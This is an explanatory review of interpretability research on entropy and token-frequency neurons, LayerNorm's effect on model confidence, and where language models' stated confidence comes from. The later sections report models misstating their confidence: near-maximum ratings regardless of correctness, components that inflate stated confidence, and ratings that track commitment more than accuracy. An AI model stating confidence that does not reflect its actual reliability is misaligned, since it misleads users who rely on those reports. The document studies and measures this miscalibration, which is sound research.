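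To find neurons that adjust the model's confidence in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix. Leaving LayerNorm aside, this gives the neuron's effect on each token's logit. They then looked for neurons with large output weights whose effect was nearly the same for every token. Such a neuron has little direct effect on the token probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

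The logits barely change because the unembedding matrix shrinks some directions of the hidden state almost to zero. Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions and, for each, a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a step in that direction. In GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 entries, the singular values drop close to zero at about the 755th direction. The remaining dozen or so directions form an effective null space, where changes to the hidden state barely affect the logits. This is surprising because a matrix that turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits could preserve all the information in them. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this null space.

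LayerNorm then turns the added length into lower confidence. Suppose the part of the state that affects the logits has length 3, and a neuron adds a part of length 4 in the unembedding's null space. The two parts are perpendicular, so the whole state has length 5. LayerNorm rescales the state to its standard size, which shrinks the first part, and therefore the logits, to 60% of what they would have been without the neuron. Doubling every entry of the state would not shrink the logits, because the first part would keep its share of the total length.

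If a neuron doubles the state's length in this way, it halves the logits (ignoring the fixed shift that some versions of LayerNorm add). For three tokens:

| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Surprisal of first token | Surprisal of third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| With the neuron | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 1.68 |

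The ranking stays the same. The neuron raises the loss by 0.27 nats if the first token comes next, but lowers it by 0.73 nats if the third does. If only those two tokens could come next, the neuron would lower the average loss, by making the model less confident, whenever the first was right less than 73% of the time. An entropy neuron can also make the model more confident. If the state already has a large component in the null space, a neuron that writes the opposite vector shortens the state and enlarges the logits.

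### Testing the route through LayerNorm

Stolfo and colleagues tested this account with a form of mediation analysis. They set one neuron's activation to its average and measured the average absolute change in per-token loss, which is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the ablation while holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value, which gives the direct effect. If the total effect is 0.010 nats and the direct effect is 0.002, LayerNorm accounts for 80% of the total.

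One experiment in GPT-2 Small compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the last layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the divisor did not significantly change the random neurons' effect, but it removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

They then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B. In every model, some neurons wrote mainly into the null space, defined here as the 1% of directions with the lowest singular values. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA 2 7B, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma. In the Pythia models and Gemma, most of the effect reaches the logits directly, so the neurons do more than raise or lower confidence.

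The test shows that the neurons affect individual predictions, but not that they improve predictions on average. A neuron that raises the loss by 0.01 nats on half the tokens and lowers it by the same amount on the other half has a total effect of 0.01 nats, even though removing it would leave the average loss unchanged.

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout helps create the null space. Dropout sets random entries to zero during training, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. The researchers compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the hidden states. With dropout, the singular values of the unembedding were generally lower, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. This supports the suspected link between dropout and the null space, but the comparison did not measure the number or strength of entropy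 neurons.

### Token frequency neurons

Shrinking all the logits moves a prediction towards giving every token the same probability, which is a poor guess when the context offers little help. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has a surprisal of 10.8 nats on every token. A model predicts better if it falls back on how often each token occurs, since "the" is far more common than "Vänern". Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's output distribution tended to be closer to the token frequencies in its public training text when the output entropy was higher.

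They then searched the last layer for neurons that control this distance. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average over the vocabulary to get a direction in logit space. A step along this direction raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones. For each neuron, they measured how ablation changed the loss, then measured the change again after restoring the logits' original position along this direction. If restoring it undoes much of the change, the neuron affects the loss largely through token frequency.

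Several neurons in Pythia 410M fitted this description, as did some in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. In the last two models, the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the clearest examples. In GPT-2 Small, however, the entropy neurons changed the distance between the output and the token frequencies much more than the token frequency neurons did.

Neuron 23.417 of Pythia 410M (number 417 in layer 23, the last, counting from zero) is a token frequency neuron whose output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Even so, when it becomes more active, the output's entropy rises and the output moves towards the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model is on average biased towards common tokens, beyond what their frequencies justify, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the frequencies.

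A model without such a bias could still need a neuron with this sign. Suppose "lake" makes up one in 10,000 tokens, and a model gives it a probability of 1% in one context out of every 100 and almost zero in the rest. Its average probability matches its frequency, but in 99% of contexts its probability is below that frequency. The probability of "the" varies much less in proportion to its average. In a typical context, the odds of "the" against "lake" are therefore higher than the frequencies imply, and lowering them brings the output closer to the frequencies.

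### Repeated text

When a passage repeats earlier text, a model can predict it by copying. Induction heads, a type of attention head, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. After "Mr. Smith" has appeared once, they favour "Smith" after the next "Mr." This prediction is usually right, but it is sometimes badly wrong because that "Mr." refers to someone else.

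Stolfo and colleagues used this situation to study entropy neurons. They repeated 100 tokens of web text once to make a sequence of 200. In the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell sharply. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially, and entropy neurons were among the final-layer neurons that changed most.

Next, they clipped each neuron's activation in the second copy to its average from the first. For neuron 11.2378, this lowered the output entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming even more certain that the repetition will continue. Since entropy in the second copy is already low, a 70% fall may be small in absolute terms. Clipping two of the other neurons, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly raised the entropy, so the neurons in this group do not all affect entropy in the same direction.

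The effect was smaller in natural text. In 1,000 passages that contained the same six-token string twice, clipping neuron 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, fired strongly only on the first few tokens of a repetition, when the repetition is least certain to continue.

The neuron also reduces the model's confidence outside repeated text. Clipping it slightly lowered the loss where GPT-2 Small was right, but raised it steeply where the model was confidently wrong. In one example, the model strongly expected "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss when a different token came next. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA 2 7B also slightly raises the loss on correct predictions and limits it on confident errors.

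To see what activates neuron 11.2378, Stolfo and colleagues disabled GPT-2 Small's three strongest induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the sequence. Disabling one head in layer 5 lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of the other two alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Other heads in layers 5 and 6 had little influence.

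They also replaced the output of the layer 5 head with its average over the second copy, which removes information about the particular token being copied but keeps what all repetitions share. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is being repeated.

This is stronger evidence that the model uses the signal than a successful probe provides, because it follows the signal from the heads that produce it to a neuron that changes the output entropy. Neuron 11.2378 raises the entropy, but in the repeated passages it is most active where the entropy is low, so a study that only correlated activations with entropy would have concluded that the neuron lowers it.

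Part of the route is still unknown. Supplying the heads' average output during the first copy did not activate the neuron much, so the neuron must also receive some other signal of repetition. For five of the six entropy neurons, most of the direct input that changed during repetition came from other components, including an attention head in the last layer and feedforward blocks in layers 8 to 10. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these components combine the induction heads' output with output from heads that detect duplicate tokens, but they did not test this.

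Repetition also changes the effect of neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M, which makes the model less confident in other text. When a passage is repeated, the neuron's activation rises in the second copy, and clipping it raises the entropy, so the neuron makes the model more confident there. The same output weights could produce both effects, because suppressing common tokens flattens a prediction dominated by them but sharpens one whose most likely token is a rare word from earlier in the passage.

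### Removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, they should stop working without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor, which normally depends on the hidden state, with a constant equal to its average. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they replaced one LayerNorm at a time while fine-tuning on web text. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. The average losses on held-out web text, in nats, were close:

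| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The models without LayerNorm have a lower loss than the originals only because of the extra training on this kind of text. Their loss is between 0.014 and 0.067 nats higher than that of the controls, and longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference.

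Baroni and colleagues then ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium together. In the original model, output entropy fell by over 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the fine-tuned control and disappeared in the model without LayerNorm, even though these neurons still had large weights and wrote into the null space.

The disappearance is nearly a mathematical necessity, because only LayerNorm and the unembedding follow the last feedforward block. If LayerNorm's divisor is constant, a change in a direction that the unembedding ignores cannot reach the logits. The 3% fall in the original model is more informative, because it shows that the neurons noticeably affect entropy on ordinary text.

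Average loss is insensitive to small errors in confidence, so the small change in loss does not mean they are unimportant. Suppose the probabilities in the example with logits 2, 1 and 0 are correct. Multiplying the logits by 1.06 then lowers the entropy by 3.1% but raises the average loss by only 0.09%, nearly the same proportions as in GPT-2 Medium. The loss changes less because, near the best scale, the extra loss grows with the square of the error in scale, while the entropy changes in proportion to the error.

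For the same reason, low average loss is weak support for Baroni and colleagues' conclusion that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. Their own measurements show a cost in confidence. In GPT-2 Medium, the average output entropy fell from 2.86 nats in the original to 2.53 without LayerNorm. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first value as 0.0019, but gives it a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

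Disabled entropy neurons can explain only part of this fall in entropy. A 3% fall from 2.86 nats is about 0.09 nats, whereas the total fall was 0.33 nats. Fine-tuning may account for some of the rest, because the total is measured from the original model rather than from the control, which was fine-tuned with LayerNorm. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with LayerNorm lowered the entropy from 2.396 to 2.358 nats, while the version without LayerNorm had an entropy of 2.381 nats, so removing LayerNorm did not make predictions more concentrated than fine-tuning alone, although calibration was slightly worse. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06 nats.

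GPT-2 XL is also an exception in the ablation test, though it is unclear how. Baroni and colleagues write that ablating its first three entropy neurons made the original model more confident instead of less. But ablation had lowered the smaller models' entropy, which means they had also become more confident.

Removing LayerNorm exposed a second way in which it limits confidence. On a sample of 10,000 sequences from the Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 nats but a median of only 1.1. Three sequences accounted for nearly all of the average. They contained characters or combinations of characters that the fine-tuning text lacked, such as tabs and page breaks, and some tokens after these had losses in the hundreds of thousands or more. LayerNorm rescales the state to a fixed size, which bounds the logits. The model without LayerNorm divides by a constant instead, so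 an unusually long state can produce logits of any size. Models can still predict ordinary text without LayerNorm, but they lose a fine adjustment of confidence and a safeguard against extreme errors.

### Newer models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B, Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They found neurons that write into the null space in all five, but in Llama-3-8B these neurons had smaller output weights than the others. Entropy neurons were originally thought to be important because they had large weights, which training penalizes, so that reasoning does not apply to Llama-3-8B.

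They also tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying when the context contradicts what a model has learned. A typical prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy and then asks the model to complete "Paris is the capital of". Tighidet and colleagues sorted the answers into those that followed the context, those that followed the model's learned knowledge and those that did neither. They then set the entropy neurons to their average activations and counted how many answers switched to the context. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons:

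| Model | Learned answers that switched | Same, random neurons | "Neither" answers that switched | Same, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 0.2% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. If these neurons favour learned knowledge over copying, ablating them should mainly turn learned answers into copied ones. Ablating entropy neurons did this more often than ablating random neurons only in Mistral and, barely, in Phi-1.5. In the other models, the extra copying came from answers that had matched neither the context nor learned knowledge. The effects are also small and depend heavily on the replacement value. Setting the neurons to their average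 activation changed the category of at most 1% of all answers. Setting them to three standard deviations above average in Llama-3-8B changed 99.5% of the answers, which probably reflects a broken model more than the neurons' normal role.

Rescaling alone cannot explain the switches, because the models always gave their most likely token, and multiplying all the logits by the same factor doesn't change which token is most likely. Llama's version of LayerNorm adds no fixed shift that could alter the ranking, and the neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer processes their output. In Llama-3-8B, some of the neurons' output must therefore have reached the logits directly and changed the answers by raising some tokens' logits relative to others.

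Entropy neurons could also help to explain why chat models tend to be more overconfident than the base models they are trained from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and chat models in the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. Largely the same neurons qualified as entropy neurons before and after post-training, so Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons do not account for the difference in confidence. The overlap alone is weak evidence for this, because the same neuron may be more or less active after post-training. A neuron can also keep the characteristic weights and have no effect, as in the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. A better test would clip the neurons in both models and compare the changes in entropy.

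No published work appears to have tested either kind of neuron in models newer than these. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies the confidence that models express in words, still relies on the 2024 account of both. Nor has anyone connected entropy neurons to the record of recent surprise that changes output entropy in Llama-3.1-70B. Researchers could repeat the surprise steering while holding the final LayerNorm's divisor at its original value. If the change in entropy largely disappeared, the surprise signal would be acting through the length of the final hidden state, and entropy neurons would be the obvious components to test next.

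## Does the model draw on this information when it states its confidence?

The models studied so far draw only slightly on next-token predictability when they state their confidence. When a chat model writes "I am 80% sure", the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer explain little of the variation in that number. Much more of the variation comes from a judgement of the answer that can be read from the hidden states just after the answer ends.

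Asking a model to state its confidence tests whether it uses this information, because it has to produce the number from its hidden states. It could use its token probabilities, a separate judgement of the answer, or neither, and some models seem to use neither. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time when a prompt only asks for a percentage. The entropy of their logits separates right from wrong answers much better than the stated percentages do. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated ratings to a small set of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

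### Certain of the answer, uncertain of the next token

Suppose that a model always names Sweden when asked which country Vänern is in, but words its reply in different ways. It might begin with "Sweden", "It", "Vänern" or "The", each with a probability of 1/4. The output entropy at the first token is then 2 bits, although the answer is always the same. The reply "Sweden" has a probability of only 25%, because the other phrasings share the rest.

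*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) therefore measures uncertainty over meanings. It samples several replies, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups, which is zero in this example. Averaging the token entropies of a reply does not solve the problem. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that uncertainty between equally good phrasings raises that average just as uncertainty about the answer would.

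The opposite case, in which the next token is predictable but the answer is uncertain, is common when a model reasons before answering. Suppose a model picks one of two methods for a maths problem with equal probability, and one method always leads it to 12 and the other to 15. Once it has written out a method, the answer token has zero entropy, but the entropy over answers across repeated attempts is 1 bit.

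In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Entropy that low means "D" had a probability of nearly 1 and should come up almost every time, so the samples presumably used a different temperature or prompt.

### A judgement stored after the answer

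*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* studies where stated confidence comes from in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The model first answered TriviaQA questions. A second prompt showed it each question with its answer, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), without reasoning. The prompt ended in a colon, and the model gave its rating immediately after it. The ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

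The model might evaluate the answer only when it reaches the final colon, or it might do so earlier and store the result. The line break before the rating instructions can help distinguish these accounts, because its hidden state cannot depend on those instructions. In 3,000 trials, linear probes could predict the rating from the hidden state at the line break in earlier layers than at the final colon. But probes could also predict the rating at positions where changing the hidden state had no effect, so the argument that the model uses this information depends on interventions.

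To get a steering direction, the researchers averaged the hidden states for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction does not simply separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

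Next, they replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which lowered the ratings of high-confidence answers to the lowest class. Restoring only the original line-break state at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none. Replacing the line-break state with an average partly disrupted the ratings. They also swapped line-break states between questions. States from low-rated answers lowered the ratings of high-rated answers, and states from high-rated answers raised the ratings of low-rated ones. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between answers with similar ratings. The line-break state therefore carries information about confidence beyond the content of a particular answer.

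To trace the route, they used a shorter prompt with ratings from 0 to 9 and blocked attention between chosen positions, 12 layers at a time:

| Blocked link | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |
| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, same as control | none |

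This is consistent with information flowing from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. However, each block left most ratings unchanged, so the information probably takes other routes too. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the colon to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the tokens in between passed the information on. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, averaging out the line-break state did not disrupt the ratings either, and probes detected the same information at the end of the reasoning.

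The experiments do not quite support the paper's conclusion that models evaluate their answers automatically while generating them. The model was rereading an answer under a prompt that began by introducing a question and an answer it had previously given, and that opening may already cause the model to evaluate the answer. Since a hidden state depends on all the text before it, the state at the line break under this prompt also differs from the one when the model wrote the answer.

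### How much the token probabilities explain

The average log probability of the answer's tokens explained 8.4% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Six such summaries, including the lowest token probability and the first token's probability, together explained 10.0%. Adding the line-break state at layer 40 raised this by 38 percentage points. By comparison, the rating Gemma gave in the first run, when it produced the answer, explained 40%. Token probabilities explained little of the variance even though, with an AUROC of 0.75, they predicted whether the answer was right slightly better than the ratings did.

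The researchers also intervened at the colon just before the answer, where the model predicts the answer's first token. Steering, restoring or averaging the hidden state there did not change the ratings. They take this as further evidence that the ratings do not come from token probabilities. But the answer's tokens may also carry information about those probabilities, as Drori's linear map suggests, and changing the state at the colon may not remove it.

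The correlation could also be weak because the same answer can be phrased in many ways. If Gemma's rating tracked the total probability of every way of saying "Sweden", it would match the probability of one particular phrasing poorly. Multiple-choice questions remove this problem because each answer is a single letter. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used such questions and examined the hidden state just before the answer. The state explained 27 percentage points of the variance in stated confidence beyond what the token probabilities explained, so phrasing cannot account for the whole gap between the two measures. It also explained 45 points of the variance in token-based confidence beyond what stated confidence explained. The paper describes stated and token-based confidence as partial readouts of one richer internal state.

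### Standing by an answer

A richer state isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For four models without extended reasoning, each given two multiple-choice tests, token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

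Kumaran then removed the part of the stated confidence that a linear model could predict from token probabilities. In the version with verbal classes, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (0.49). The extra information in the ratings therefore seems to reflect the model's willingness to commit to its answer. It could still be a sincere judgement in the sense that the model acts on it, as a person acts on a misconception.

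The hidden states show a similar pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, even though the model had not yet seen the choice. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. Steering along a direction for stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

Token probabilities lose their advantage over stated confidence in reasoning models. Stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven comparisons, probably because the probability of the final answer token reflects little of the uncertainty in the reasoning before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even for identical answers.

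### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked whether the direction that predicts accuracy also sets the confidence the model states. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the model to solve a problem in one prompt, and in a separate prompt asked it to state, without solving the problem, how likely it was to succeed. To measure accuracy, they sampled 50 solutions per question and counted the correct ones.

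In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe predicted this accuracy with a test R² of 0.55, and another predicted the stated confidence with an R² of 0.85. The cosine similarity between the two probe directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. This is weak evidence that the two are encoded separately, because probes with perpendicular directions can still give identical outputs. For example, if two entries of the hidden state always hold the same number, one probe can use the first entry and the other probe the second. Miao and Ungar therefore also removed ten directions that predicted accuracy. The confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its R², so stated confidence occupies largely different directions.

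They then steered the stated confidence using a direction found by comparing high and low ratings of the same question under 11 instructions, some of which told the model to be cautious and others to trust itself. Steering Mistral on competition maths problems moved its average stated confidence from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. The direction therefore affects the stated number, but it may represent an instruction to sound cautious more than the model's own doubt.

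Finally, Miao and Ungar connected the two signals. For each question, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the chance of success and chose the steering strength that would make the model state roughly that number. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, on the maths problems:

| Model | Token probability of the answer | Stated confidence | Stated confidence with steering |
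|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5 | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The token probabilities probably do so badly because the final answer is nearly certain once the model has written out its solution, right or wrong. The improvement from steering shows that the hidden states contain a usable estimate of accuracy that the model's stated confidence mostly doesn't reflect. It does not show that the model can use this estimate on its own when it states its confidence, because the researchers supplied the connection and could have used the same method to make the model state almost any number.

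Miao and Ungar also report that reasoning disrupts stated confidence. The directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. But the joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they say they always took hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. The reversal must therefore come from the combined request.

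### Before and after solving

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they answered, on nine sets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. The later rating was usually somewhat better. On maths, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79 and GPT-5.4's from 0.72 to 0.75, but on logic Claude's fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

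In five open models, linear probes on the hidden states predicted correctness better than the stated confidence did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC before the answer and 0.07 to 0.15 after it. The probes also had much lower calibration error on factual and logical questions, but that comparison favours them because training on about 1,000 labelled examples also fitted them to how often the model was right on such questions. AUROC is the fairer measure because matching that overall rate does not raise it.

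Kale does not compare the probes with token probabilities. The results therefore show that models' ratings omit some information that the probes can read, but they don't show whether that information was already available in the output distribution. Other work on probes that catch errors has the same limitation.

Some of the information the later probes detected was already present before the answer. Kale trained a predictor on the earlier states to match the later probe's estimates instead of the right-or-wrong labels. On factual questions, this raised the predictor's AUROC from 0.696 to 0.731, compared with 0.756 for the later probe. Such predictors did not transfer reliably between domains, so they may rely on signs of difficulty specific to one kind of question.

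### Training a model to report its own probabilities

All these studies test what models report about an answer. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) uses questions about single tokens, such as what probability the model gave to the token that followed "cat", or how high its output entropy was there. The correct reply is known exactly because it comes from the model's own computation. Geiping argues that ordinary training gives models no feedback on their internal states, so they cannot learn from it to report those states accurately. Models trained on such questions learned to report token entropy and several other internal quantities without losing other abilities.

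A model could report its confidence correctly by guessing from the text, so Geiping's definition requires the report to change when the internal state changes, even if the text stays the same. Steering along the entropy curve could test this. It barely altered the actual output entropy of Llama-3.1-70B, but if it shifted the entropy that a trained model reports, the report would depend on the encoded estimate and not only on the text.
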